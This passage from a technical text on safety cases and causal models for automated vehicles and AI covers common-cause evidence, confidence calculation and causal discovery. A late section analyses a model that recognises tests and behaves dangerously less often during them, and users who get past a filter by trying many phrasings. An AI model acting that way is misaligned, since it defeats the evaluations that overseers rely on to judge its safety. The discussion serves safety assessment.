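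For a bad detector, the probability of passing one test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5 per cent. If a second test uses other pictures labelled by an unconnected team, a bad detector passes both with probability 0.145² = 2.1 per cent. If the same team labelled both sets under the same instructions, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 10.2 per cent. After the detector has passed, the chance that it is bad is:

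| Tests passed | Chance that the detector is bad |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 3.5% |
| Two, labelled by the same team | 2.5% |
| Two, labelled by unconnected teams | 0.5% |

The labels are a common cause, like the rain. More tests with the same labels could not reduce the doubt below 2.4 per cent, just as more channels could not reduce the failure probability below βQ.

A shared simulator can also be a common cause of error in separate studies. Heavy rain looked harmless in the CARLA simulations of a cyclist at a junction because the simulator did not implement the rain's effect. A second study in the same simulator, with a different detector and junction, would probably have agreed with the first and added nothing to the evidence about rain.

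### Arguments with two legs

Assessors of critical software sometimes ask for two separate lines of argument, or "legs". A British defence standard suggested supporting a claim with both a logical proof and statistical testing, in the hope that a weakness in one would not affect the other. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood connect this hope with the older practice of building systems from diverse channels.

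Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, put such an argument into a Bayesian network. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In the testing leg, the program completes several thousand tests without a failure, according to an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output was correct. In the verification leg, a proof shows that the program meets its specification. The arrows are:

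```
specification correct? → oracle correct?
specification correct? → program's failure probability
specification correct? and failure probability → result of the proof
oracle correct? and failure probability → result of the tests
```

The two legs, proof and testing, share the specification. If it is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong property, and the test oracle built from it may contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Wright conservatively assume that a program always passes a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

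In one of their calculations, the specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent about the claim, and the tests alone leave 7.4 per cent. With both legs together, the network gives a doubt of 6.2 per cent, so the proof adds little to the tests. Multiplying the two separate figures, as if the legs were independent, would give 0.9 per cent.

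They also give a more favourable example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent and both together leave 4.5 per cent. This example makes the method look better than it should. The text describes the link between specification and oracle as positive, but in the probabilities they list, the oracle is correct in 71 per cent of cases when the specification is wrong and in only 38 per cent when it is right. If we reverse this link to match the text and leave everything else unchanged, their formula gives a doubt of about 9 per cent.

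### When good news lowers confidence

So far, a common cause has only reduced the benefit of a second piece of evidence. Littlewood and Wright also find cases where the second piece does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The assessor in this example is almost certain that the specification is right, but gives the program only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect. Almost no imperfect program can pass the proof against a correct specification, so the probability of a pass is less than 1 per cent if the specification is correct, whereas a pass is certain if it is wrong. When the program passes, the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong therefore rises from 0.03 per cent to almost 4 per cent. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification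 nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 successful tests offer little reassurance in that case.

A single leg can have the same effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent. If the specification was correct, the assessor expected the program to fail about seven times in that many tests. The absence of failures therefore suggests that the oracle is broken, and the probability that it is broken rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent.

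If either of two redundant channels can stop the car, adding the second cannot increase the number of pedestrians the car fails to detect. A second piece of evidence, however, can lower confidence in the safety claim, because it is also evidence about the assumptions behind the first.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. Their cautious assumptions also make it stronger, since a wrong specification would not really let every program pass. The effect disappears for tests if the claim is that the program never fails at all. A perfect program always passes the tests in their model, so

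P(perfect | pass) = P(perfect) / P(pass)

and this cannot be smaller than P(perfect). A milder result may matter more in practice. In one example, almost 20,000 successful tests raise the confidence from 59 to 71 per cent if they are the only evidence, but after a successful proof they raise it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Drawing the causes of a test result

Suppose a manufacturer supports the claim that a detector finds pedestrians with a test on recorded pictures, a simulation and a trial with dummies on a track. An argument diagram would show three circles under the claim, and a reader might take them for three independent reasons to believe it. To check, an engineer can ask of each result what could have produced a pass other than a good detector, and then look for the causes of those causes. The answers might be:

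```
list of pedestrian types ─┬─→ choice of pictures     ──→ picture test
                          ├─→ simulated pedestrians  ──→ simulation
                          └─→ choice of dummies      ──→ track trial
```

If the list leaves out people lying on the road, a detector that cannot find them may pass all three tests. The engineer can model this as a fault tree with the top event "a bad detector passes every test". An incomplete list is then a minimal cut set with one member. Safety engineers would not accept such a single point of failure in the car's design, and they need not accept it in the evidence.

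The drawing also shows where extra effort would help. The manufacturer could check the list against accident records, or choose the pictures for one test without using the list. If neither is possible, the manufacturer should state in the argument that it assumes the list is complete. In the labelling example, suppose an audit reduces the chance of faulty labels from 10 to 1 per cent. Two tests with the audited labels would then leave a doubt of 0.3 per cent, slightly less than two tests labelled by unconnected teams. Checking a common cause can therefore reduce doubt more than adding a second test that avoids it.

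The engineer may still overlook a common cause. To search for one, the engineer can damage detectors on purpose, for example by retraining them without any pictures of cyclists, and put them through both tests. Suppose each test wrongly passes 10 out of 100 damaged detectors. If the tests make independent mistakes, about one detector should pass both. If eight do, the tests share a blind spot, and the engineer can examine those eight detectors to find it. This works only for kinds of damage that someone has thought of. If both tests leave out people lying on the road, the method would not reveal the omission unless someone had damaged a detector's ability to recognise them.

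## From causal model to safety claim, premise by premise

An incomplete list of pedestrian types undermines the causal model as well as the tests. The manufacturer uses the model to calculate how often the car will miss a pedestrian, then claims in the safety case that the real figure is no higher. The claim follows from the calculation if five premises are true:

1. The engineers have modelled every cause that matters, or have put an upper limit on what the remaining causes contribute.
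2. The arrows in the causal graph are right, and so are the missing arrows.
3. The engineers have estimated the strength of each influence closely enough.
4. Each safety measure breaks the intended path and opens no new one.
5. The mechanisms that engineers measured in testing still hold in operation.

Comparing the calculated risk with the acceptance criterion is then arithmetic. Burton treated all of this as a single inductive step from test results to safety claim. Dividing the step into premises lets an assessor ask for evidence on each one and makes a false premise easier to find, though it doesn't make the inference any safer.

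### The argument drawn as a safety case

Take the car whose sensors both do badly in heavy rain. Its camera misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.53 per cent otherwise, its radar misses 20 and 1.05 per cent, and its fusion program fails in 1 encounter in 10,000. Suppose that the acceptance criterion allows at most 15 missed pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and that the manufacturer has logged 100,000 test encounters, of which 1,000 took place in heavy rain. In outline, with G for a goal and Sn for a solution, the argument is:

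```
G0: In operation, the car misses at most 15 pedestrians in 10,000
├── G1: Causes outside the model add no more than a stated amount
│     Sn1: log of test encounters, sorted by type
│     Objection: nobody can count causes that nobody has thought of
├── G2: The arrows and the missing arrows are right
│     Sn2: record of the grounds for each arrow and each omission
│     Objection: different graphs can fit the same data
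├── G3: The miss rates are close enough to the truth
│     Sn3: miss rates for each kind of weather, with intervals
│     Objection: the conditions that matter most are rare
├── G4: Each safety measure works and creates no new danger
│     Sn4: tests with the measure on and off, new hazard analysis
│     Objection: engineers test a measure on the path they had in mind
└── G5: What held in testing holds in operation
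      Sn5: weather records, monitoring of the first cars
      Objection: operation differs in ways that nobody recorded
```

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) set out requirements for the safety arguments of automated vehicles in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*. Like Hawkins and colleagues, they would divide this drawing into a risk argument and a confidence argument. Premise 4 is about the car, so it belongs in the risk argument. Premises 2 and 3 are about the model, so most of their support would move to the confidence argument. Someone who read only the risk argument would see the calculated risk but not most of the premises behind it.

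The drawing also involves two kinds of probability. The 15 in 10,000 is part of the claim, while an assessor's confidence that the claim is true is a judgement about the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the second kind to a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are wrong one time in twenty. A manufacturer can often raise an assessor's confidence by claiming less. An assessor who doubts that the car misses at most 15 pedestrians in 10,000 may readily accept a limit of 50 in 10,000.

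### Estimating what the list leaves out

In his seminar slides *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) asks whether an argument has addressed every possible cause of a functional insufficiency. He rates this uncertainty as severe, because the causes can be so entangled that engineers cannot identify them directly, and suggests systematic safety analysis and targeted experiments. Because people may also disagree about what a pedestrian is, he suggests a simpler requirement, that the system detect all obstacles, human or not. Engineers then no longer need a complete list of what people can look like, but the car will also stop for some objects that are not people, such as cardboard boxes.

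Engineers can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out without knowing what is missing. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose engineers sort N encounters into types and find that n₁ of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

P(next encounter is of an unseen type) ≈ n₁ / N

To see why, suppose we remove one encounter from the log at random. If its type occurred only once, the remaining encounters include no example of it. This happens with probability n₁/N, and the next encounter is about as likely to be of a type not yet in the log.

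Suppose the engineers sort their 100,000 encounters by posture, clothing, carried objects and surroundings, and find 20 types that occur once and 15 that occur twice. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is then about 20/100,000, or 2 in 10,000. Even if the car missed every pedestrian of an unseen type, this would add only about 2 misses per 10,000 encounters. The standard error is usually approximated by √(n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice and N is the number of encounters. Here it is about 0.7 in 10,000, so a cautious engineer would add two standard errors and allow for about 3.4 in 10,000.

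The engineers also can't estimate a miss rate for the types that occurred only once. The same method puts these types' combined share of future encounters at about 2n₂/N, or 3 in 10,000. If the engineers assumed the worst about these as well, the two groups would use up a third of the acceptance criterion. They could instead stage the 20 rare types on a test track and measure how the car handles them.

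The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent draws from the conditions of operation. If the test cars pass the same bus stop every morning, they will meet the same unusual pedestrian several times, and n₁ will be too small.
- The engineers fix the types before they count. If they merge "crouching" with "kneeling", n₁ may fall although nothing on the road has changed. With a single type called "pedestrian" the estimate is zero, and if every picture is its own type it is 100 per cent.
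- The log includes the pedestrians whom the car missed. If the car saves only what it detects, people whom it never detects cannot appear in the log even once.
- The streets stay the same. No count of last year's encounters could include a scooter that went on sale this spring.

An unseen cause can also be present in a familiar type of encounter. Suppose the camera sometimes misses people under a new kind of street lamp because the lamp flickers in time with the shutter. If the engineers did not record the type of lamp, these pedestrians look ordinary in the log, and the Good–Turing estimate does not account for them.

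The engineers can look for hidden causes of this sort by comparing the total number of pedestrians missed by the whole car with the model's prediction, which is about 35 for the 100,000 test encounters. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that something is missing from the model. But chance could easily move the count by a dozen in either direction, so a hidden cause that adds 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, or 10 in the whole log, would probably go unnoticed.

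### How close is close enough

Whether engineers can establish premise 2 for a street, or for the inside of a neural network, is a large, separate question. For now, we assume that the graph is right.

The more a miss rate affects the result, the more precisely the engineers must know it. In operation, 5 per cent of encounters take place in heavy rain, where the radar misses a fifth of the pedestrians. Each percentage point added to the camera's miss rate in heavy rain therefore adds 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 1 missed pedestrian per 10,000 encounters. In other weather, even doubling the camera's miss rate would add only about half a missed pedestrian per 10,000 encounters.

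The engineers therefore need precise figures for heavy rain, where they have the least data. In 1,000 rainy encounters the camera missed 100 pedestrians, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate of about 8.3 to 12.0 per cent. The rain's contribution could then be from 8 to 12 missed pedestrians in 10,000, before the engineers allow for any error in the radar's figure. Another 50,000 test encounters in dry weather would hardly narrow that range.

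The calculation also assumes that the camera and radar fail independently once the weather is known. The engineers could avoid this assumption by counting the pedestrians whom both sensors missed in the rain. They would expect about 20 in 1,000 encounters, but the interval for the contribution to the overall rate would widen to between 6.5 and 15 in 10,000.

### A measure that works on the wrong part of the car

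In Gleirscher and Carlan's argument pattern, engineers take each comparatively probable minimal cut set of a fault tree and claim that a design change either eliminates it or brings the failure rate below an acceptable maximum. For FMEA, they can combine several measures against one failure mode. In the train example, more robust sensors, a fault detector in the controller and a wiring check during assembly all address a wrongly calculated door position.

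The pattern fits the first half of premise 4 well, that the measure breaks the intended path. The second half, that the measure opens no new path, is harder to argue with this pattern because the engineers examine each measure against the cause that prompted it. Gleirscher and Carlan also leave out common-cause failures to keep the pattern simple, but a new measure can introduce such a failure.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a jet that washes the camera lens in heavy rain. In tests, the camera's miss rate in heavy rain falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and the engineers record a success. But the jet also leaves a film of water on the cover of the radar next to the camera, which raises the radar's miss rate in heavy rain from 20 to 40 per cent. The jet has weakened the causal path from rain to the camera but opened another from the jet to the radar. Pedestrians are only as safe as before, because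 the share that both sensors miss in heavy rain was 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent before the change and is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 per cent after it.

A test of the complete car with the jet on and off, in otherwise identical rain, would have revealed this. Such a test is an intervention on the measure, and engineers running it should check every hazard in the safety case, including hard braking for no reason. They also need to repeat the hazard analysis on the changed design. Neither step guarantees that they will find a new causal path, because the people looking for side effects usually share the designers' assumptions about the car. The new radar problem might appear only after months of hard water have left a deposit on the cover.

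### Carrying a result from test to operation

The camera missed 0.62 per cent of pedestrians in the tests. It will miss 1 per cent in operation, although nothing about the camera changes. The difference comes from the weather:

- In tests: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.53% = 0.62%
- In operation: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53% = 1.00%

Carrying a causal finding from one setting to another in this way is called transport. If P stands for probabilities in testing, P* for probabilities in operation and z for the conditions that differ, the simplest transport formula is

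P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The sum runs over all values of z. To find the effect of a new lens, x, on missed pedestrians, y, the engineers measure the effect separately for each kind of weather in testing and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in operation. They need no crash data from operation, only weather records.

For the whole car, the correction decides whether the manufacturer can make the claim. The engineers also have to correct the Good–Turing estimate, because the test cars drove in less rain than customers will. Suppose 6 of the 20 types that occurred once appeared in heavy rain. The chance of an unseen type is then 6 in 1,000 in heavy rain and 14 in 99,000 in other weather. The contributions, in missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters, are:

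| | Tests (1% heavy rain) | Operation (5% heavy rain) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors miss, heavy rain | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Both sensors miss, other weather | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fusion program fails | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unseen types, if the car misses them all | 2.00 | 4.34 |
| Total | 5.55 | 15.87 |

The test figures are far below the acceptance criterion of 15, and the figures for operation are above it. The manufacturer could respond by restricting when the car drives. If the car detected four out of five periods of heavy rain and did not drive in them, only about 1 per cent of the remaining encounters would be in heavy rain, and the total would fall almost to the test figure. Premise 4 would then apply to the new rule, because a car that stops at the roadside in a cloudburst may endanger other drivers.

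The transport formula is valid only if the settings have no relevant difference except how common each value of z is. Bareinboim and Pearl represent differences between settings in the causal graph by adding a marker with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism changes. If the marker points only to the weather, reweighting is enough. If it also points to the camera's misses, perhaps because customers' lenses are scratched and the test lenses were new, P(y | do(x), z) from the test setting no longer applies, and the engineers need new measurements of the camera.

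If it never snowed during the tests, nobody has measured the miss rate for snow that the formula needs. "Heavy rain" may also cover different conditions, for example an average of 12 millimetres an hour where the engineers tested and 30 where the customers live. The formula would then give too low a miss rate, even though the weather records showed the right share of heavy rain.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use "assurance uncertainty" to mean the unknown difference between the success rate in testing and the success rate in operation. Some of it arises because the mixture of inputs differs between the two, which the transport formula can correct. The rest arises because the test measures something other than what the safety guarantee covers. Recall, the proportion of pedestrians that the network finds, describes performance on single pictures, whereas the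 guarantee concerns whether the car does something dangerous, so reweighting the pictures cannot remove this part of the uncertainty.

Monitoring the first cars in service gives the most direct check. In the cars' first 10,000 encounters, the engineers should find about 100 pedestrians whom the camera missed, and a count above 120 would suggest that a mechanism has changed. They need to find these pedestrians without relying on the radar, because otherwise they will count only the people it detected. Loba and colleagues require a safety argument to cover the vehicle's whole life, including what the manufacturer does after deployment.

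### When nobody can list the conditions

A pedestrian detector has one task and a known set of roads, whereas a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, answers questions about tax and chemistry and may also write and run software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that the risks of such models have become intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope, because the models have too many applications. For the transport formula, the developer of such a model has neither a complete list of values for z nor the probabilities P*(z).

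Khlaaf also rejects fault trees and FMEA for AI systems because software does not fail at random, which is much the same reason Leveson objects to boxes labelled "Software Fails". Engineers can still estimate a pedestrian detector's failure rate if they know how often each kind of picture occurs. Nobody knows this for a general-purpose model, so the objection is much harder to answer there.

Khlaaf's remedy is to define an operational design domain for AI systems, as car makers do for vehicles. A hospital could then argue for the safety of a model that only summarises referral letters for its own doctors. But a developer who releases the underlying model to everybody would still lack a domain. Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intend, since the intended behaviour may cause harm. "The model does what its developers intend" would therefore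 be the wrong top claim for a safety case.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three ways in which modern AI systems differ from those for which engineers designed safety cases. Each of them undermines a different premise:

- Developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after deployment or in tests that resemble it. The causal model then lacks paths that begin with those capabilities, which affects premise 1.
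- Evaluators often have no stable ground truth. They can count missed pedestrians, but they cannot count wrong answers to a question on which experts disagree, so the estimates for premise 3 have no firm basis.
- A company that builds on another company's model may not control its updates. The mechanism it measured in testing can change overnight, which affects premise 5.

Lee and colleagues note that when there is no ground truth, evaluators tend to argue by comparison, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A comparison avoids the need for an absolute failure rate, but it inherits the faults of the baseline, which may be a group of officials whose error rate nobody ever measured. Lee and colleagues propose handling updates by keeping the safety case connected to current measurements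 and revising it throughout the system's life. This helps the owner notice a change, though possibly only after users have encountered it.

### Users who adapt and models that recognise a test

People who want to misuse a model change what they do when a developer adds a safety measure, whereas rain does not get heavier when a manufacturer improves a camera. Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of 100 harmful requests when testers try each request once. A user who tries up to 50 phrasings of a request gets an answer with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The probability is higher if the user learns from each refusal.

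The filter changes which requests people send, so the causal graph has an arrow from the filter to the requests. The developer therefore needs the mixture of requests expected once the filter is in place, P*(z | do(filter)), rather than the mixture seen before it, P*(z). The Good–Turing estimate fails for a similar reason, since attackers deliberately look for types of request that the developer has not seen. Paying skilled people to attack the model gives better evidence, but the result depends on how their skill and patience compare with those of real attackers.

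Another difficulty arises if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone having programmed it to do so.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 0.1 per cent of tasks when it recognises a test and in 5 per cent when it does not, and that it recognises 90 per cent of the tests. The developers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59 per cent, but the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, will be 5 per cent. If the developers knew which tests the model had recognised, they could discard them and use the rest. If it recognised every test, they would have no data on how it behaves when it does not recognise one, just as a manufacturer who never tested in snow has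 no miss rate for snow. Developers can try to prevent this by building tests out of real requests, so that the model has fewer clues to tell tests from real use.

Some developers avoid most of these questions by arguing that the model cannot do the harmful thing at all. Barrett and colleagues analyse such an "inability argument" for cyber attacks. Its top claim, that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on the claims that the model would not significantly help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. If both claims are true, the developer doesn't need to model filters or persistent users, because the first step on the path to harm is blocked. But testers must be sure that they have drawn out everything the model can do, and the argument fails once a new version acquires the ability. The developer then has to argue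 that safeguards control the model or that the model can be trusted not to use the ability, which again requires the difficult premises.

### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five premises. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five premises are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. However the doubts are related, the probability is at least 75 per cent, because five doubts of 5 per cent add up to 25 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the assessor would need about 99 per cent confidence in each premise. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a seven-component fragment of the cyber safety case and found that 95 per cent confidence in the fragment required 99.3 per cent in every component. They doubt that anyone could reach that level of confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete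 safety case has many more components.

Multiplying in this way is too pessimistic in one respect, because a claim can be true even if a premise is false. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, therefore divide the argument according to whether its assumptions hold:

P(claim) = P(assumptions hold) × P(claim | they hold) + P(they fail) × P(claim | they fail)

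One example is the claim that a network will not miss construction signs, assuming that the camera works and the weather is within specification. The chance that the claim is true even when these assumptions fail depends on "resilience", here a program that detects the failure and switches the function off. Suppose the assumptions have a 95 per cent chance of holding, and the claim is true in 99 per cent of cases when they hold and 60 per cent when they do not. The claim then has a 97 per cent chance of being true overall, compared with the 94 per cent given by multiplying 95 per cent by 99 per cent. An engineer can therefore raise the overall figure by preparing for the assumptions to fail as well as by checking them.

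Herd and colleagues calculate with subjective logic, which separates disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it. An opinion consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. From r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for having no evidence at the start. The expected success rate is b + a × u, where a, the base rate, is usually 0.5. If an assessor trusts the source of the evidence only to a degree t, Herd and Burton multiply b and d by t and add the remainder to the uncertainty u.

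Take a detector that must find at least 98 per cent of pedestrians and finds 99,500 out of 100,000 in a test, a recall of 99.5 per cent. Suppose the assessor has 98.5 per cent trust in the test data. The calculation is:

- Belief: 0.985 × 0.995 = 0.980
- Disbelief: 0.985 × 0.005 = 0.005
- Uncertainty: what remains, or 0.015
- Expected recall: 0.980 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 98.76 per cent

The expected recall is still above the target, but the 95 per cent interval for this opinion starts at about 96.3 per cent. The assessor therefore cannot be confident that the detector meets its target, even though the raw test result appeared to clear it comfortably.

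In their example, Herd and Burton trained a network that recognised 470 of 480 pictures of construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. After allowing for the size of the test and for errors in the network's confidence scores, they recommend assuming at most 94 per cent. Their intervals seem to be wider than the 95 per cent intervals they claim to be. For 470 successes and 10 failures, a 95 per cent interval starts at about 96.2 per cent, but they give 95.6 per cent for this step, which fits a 99 per cent interval. They also show that gaps in the test data can lower the bound much further, to 70 per cent if the test set covers 90 per cent of the specified conditions.

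### What the number depends on

With an uncertainty of 0.015, the test of 100,000 pedestrians counts as much as a perfectly trusted test of about 131. A test of a million would hardly change the result. It is reasonable for doubt about the data to limit what more of the same data can show, as faulty labels did for repeated tests. But the figure of 131 depends on the conventional weight of 2. A weight of 10 would leave the expected recall unchanged and raise the lower bound from 96.3 to about 97.8 per cent. Herd and Burton say that the right weight depends on the application, and that experiments are still needed to check how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

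NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway made a broader criticism in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They reviewed a range of proposals for calculating confidence and found that proponents usually supported them with an example in which the answer looked plausible, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as a partial basis for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

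The traffic-sign example has the weakness they describe. A recall of 94 per cent is a plausible cautious figure, but nobody compared it with the network's recall on real roads. It is also unclear why errors in the confidence scores should reduce trust in a count of recognised signs, since the count is the same whether those scores are 60 or 99 per cent. The calculation is still useful for comparing doubts. In both examples, it suggests that an assessor should focus on the quality of the data rather than the size of the test, and small errors in the figures would not change that conclusion.

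### Looking for reasons to reject the claim

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes numerical confidence but also requires people to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts about an argument. "The test pictures include nobody lying on the road" is a defeater for the claim that the detector finds pedestrians. Engineers can work out what to do next from a defeater, but not from a confidence of 96 per cent. They can show that the defeater is false, accept it as a residual risk, or change the car or the argument so that it no longer applies.

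Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to join the search with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They prioritise doubts by how much each could reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. Rough probabilities are good enough for this, and Barrett and colleagues get some of theirs from language models playing experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. Others can repeat the procedure, but if the simulated experts all rely on the same model, they may agree because they share its mistakes.

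Counting how many defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) have been eliminated does not measure confidence in the argument. Herd and Burton describe an older proposal in which an argument with five defeaters, three of them eliminated, has a confidence of 3/5. They point out that this fraction indicates only the argument's relative strength and does not mean 60 per cent confidence. Either of the two remaining defeaters might be trivial, or might be enough to invalidate the whole case. The fraction also omits any defeaters that nobody has found.

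A manufacturer can estimate how many defeaters remain undiscovered by asking two teams to search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it found about two thirds of all the defeaters, so there are probably about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 5. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. If both teams learned from the same textbooks, they will find many of the same defeaters, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

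## Where the structure of the causal model comes from

An assessor can ask the engineers to justify any arrow in the car's causal graph, or the absence of one. The engineers may have drawn the graph from expert knowledge, tested it in experiments or inferred it from recorded data. These sources have different weaknesses, so a graph that has to support a safety claim usually needs more than one.

### Arrows from expert knowledge

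Koopmann and colleagues start with two variables, the condition under suspicion (such as heavy rain) and a measure of danger (such as braking distance). Experts then add whatever they think influences either variable or connects the two. Every variable needs a range of values and a unit. "Bad weather" has neither, so the experts must replace it with something like rainfall in millimetres per hour or leave it among the background factors. If the arrows form a loop, the experts refine the graph until the loop disappears. Much of the knowledge is ordinary physics. For the slippery road, the researchers used published models of how a tyre's temperature affects its grip.

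Existing safety analyses can also supply a causal model's arrows. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) turn a hazard analysis and fault trees into a Bayesian network for a self-parking car. They list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each ability depends on. They then trace the hazard of hitting a hidden pedestrian back to measurable conditions, including fog, light and speed. While the car is driving, the network combines these conditions with other evidence to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

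They also used a program to refine the limits of the permitted conditions from simulated drives. Under one of the resulting rules, at certain sun angles and fog values, the car is within its permitted conditions if the vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux and outside them if it is brighter. Bright headlights may cause glare in that simulator, or the drives with bright headlights may have differed in some other way. The program found only a pattern, so the rule does not show that dimming the headlights would make the car safer.

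Experts are often better at naming conditions than at working out how they interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that the range of a single condition can be quite evident, but the connections between conditions are almost impossible to define beforehand if they depend on something as complex as the weather. They instead compute the region of permitted conditions from recorded data. A monitor can use this region to check whether the current combination of conditions resembles the recorded ones. But the region doesn't show which conditions affect which, so an engineer can't use it to decide which condition to change.

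A language model can add candidates to the experts' list. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest letting such models propose hypotheses, for example that something is hiding a pedestrian, but taking the probability of each hypothesis from observations or calibrated predictions. The same approach would suit causal graphs. A language model trained on engineering texts will probably suggest both that heat slows a processor down and that a busy processor gets hot, but those texts cannot show which effect matters in a particular car. It is also hard to test fairly how well language models draw causal graphs, because the test needs a system whose correct graph nobody has published. Otherwise, the model may have learned the graph from a paper.

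### Three variables and a fan

Suppose the logs of a test fleet record three things about each encounter: whether the processor was hot (T), whether it had a backlog of unprocessed pictures (B) and whether the car missed the pedestrian (M). The processor is hot in 20 per cent of encounters. A backlog occurs in 30 per cent of encounters with a hot processor and 5 per cent of the others, or 10 per cent overall. The car misses 5 per cent of pedestrians when there is a backlog and 0.2 per cent when there is none, whatever the temperature. Overall, it misses 68 in 10,000. An engineer wants to know whether a fan that keeps the processor cool would reduce this number.

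| Graph | Meaning | Misses in 10,000 with the fan |
|---|---|---|
| T → B → M | Heat slows the processor, which causes a backlog and then misses | 44 |
| T ← B → M | A backlog makes the processor work harder and heat up, and also causes misses | 68 |
| T ← B ← M | Misses cause a backlog, which heats the processor | 68 |

All three graphs fit the logs perfectly. In the first, the probability that a hot processor and a backlog occur together is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 per cent. In the second, it is 0.10 × 0.60, also 6 per cent, because the logs show a backlog in 10 per cent of encounters and a hot processor in 60 per cent of those. The graphs also agree on every other combination, so a longer log would not help the engineer choose between them.

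The graphs agree because they imply the same independence. Once we know whether there was a backlog, also knowing the temperature doesn't help us predict misses. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Without further assumptions, observational data can at best narrow the choice to one class of equivalent graphs.

The graph T → B ← M belongs to a different class. If it were right, heat and misses would be unrelated overall and related only among encounters with a backlog. We can rule it out from the logs, because the car misses 164 pedestrians in 10,000 when the processor is hot and 44 when it is cool. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, explains that programs which infer graphs from independences search for such colliders first, because no other structure can be identified directly.

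Knowledge from outside the logs can narrow the choice further. If the engineer knows that the backlog always began before the car missed the pedestrian, she can discard T ← B ← M. But she still has to choose between the first two graphs, and only one of them gives her a reason to buy the fan.

### Faithfulness and hidden common causes

A program that infers a graph from independences usually assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Howard considers violations rare because the effects have to cancel exactly.

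In engineered systems, however, the match may be deliberate. Suppose each degree of slope takes 3 km/h off a car's speed, and the cruise control opens the throttle just enough to add 3 km/h back. Speed in the logs is then uncorrelated with both slope and throttle. A discovery program that relied on these correlations would leave out the arrows from slope and throttle to speed, although disconnecting the throttle on a hill would slow the car at once. Many safety measures are likewise meant to keep a disturbance from having an effect, so the better they work, the harder they are to find in the logs.

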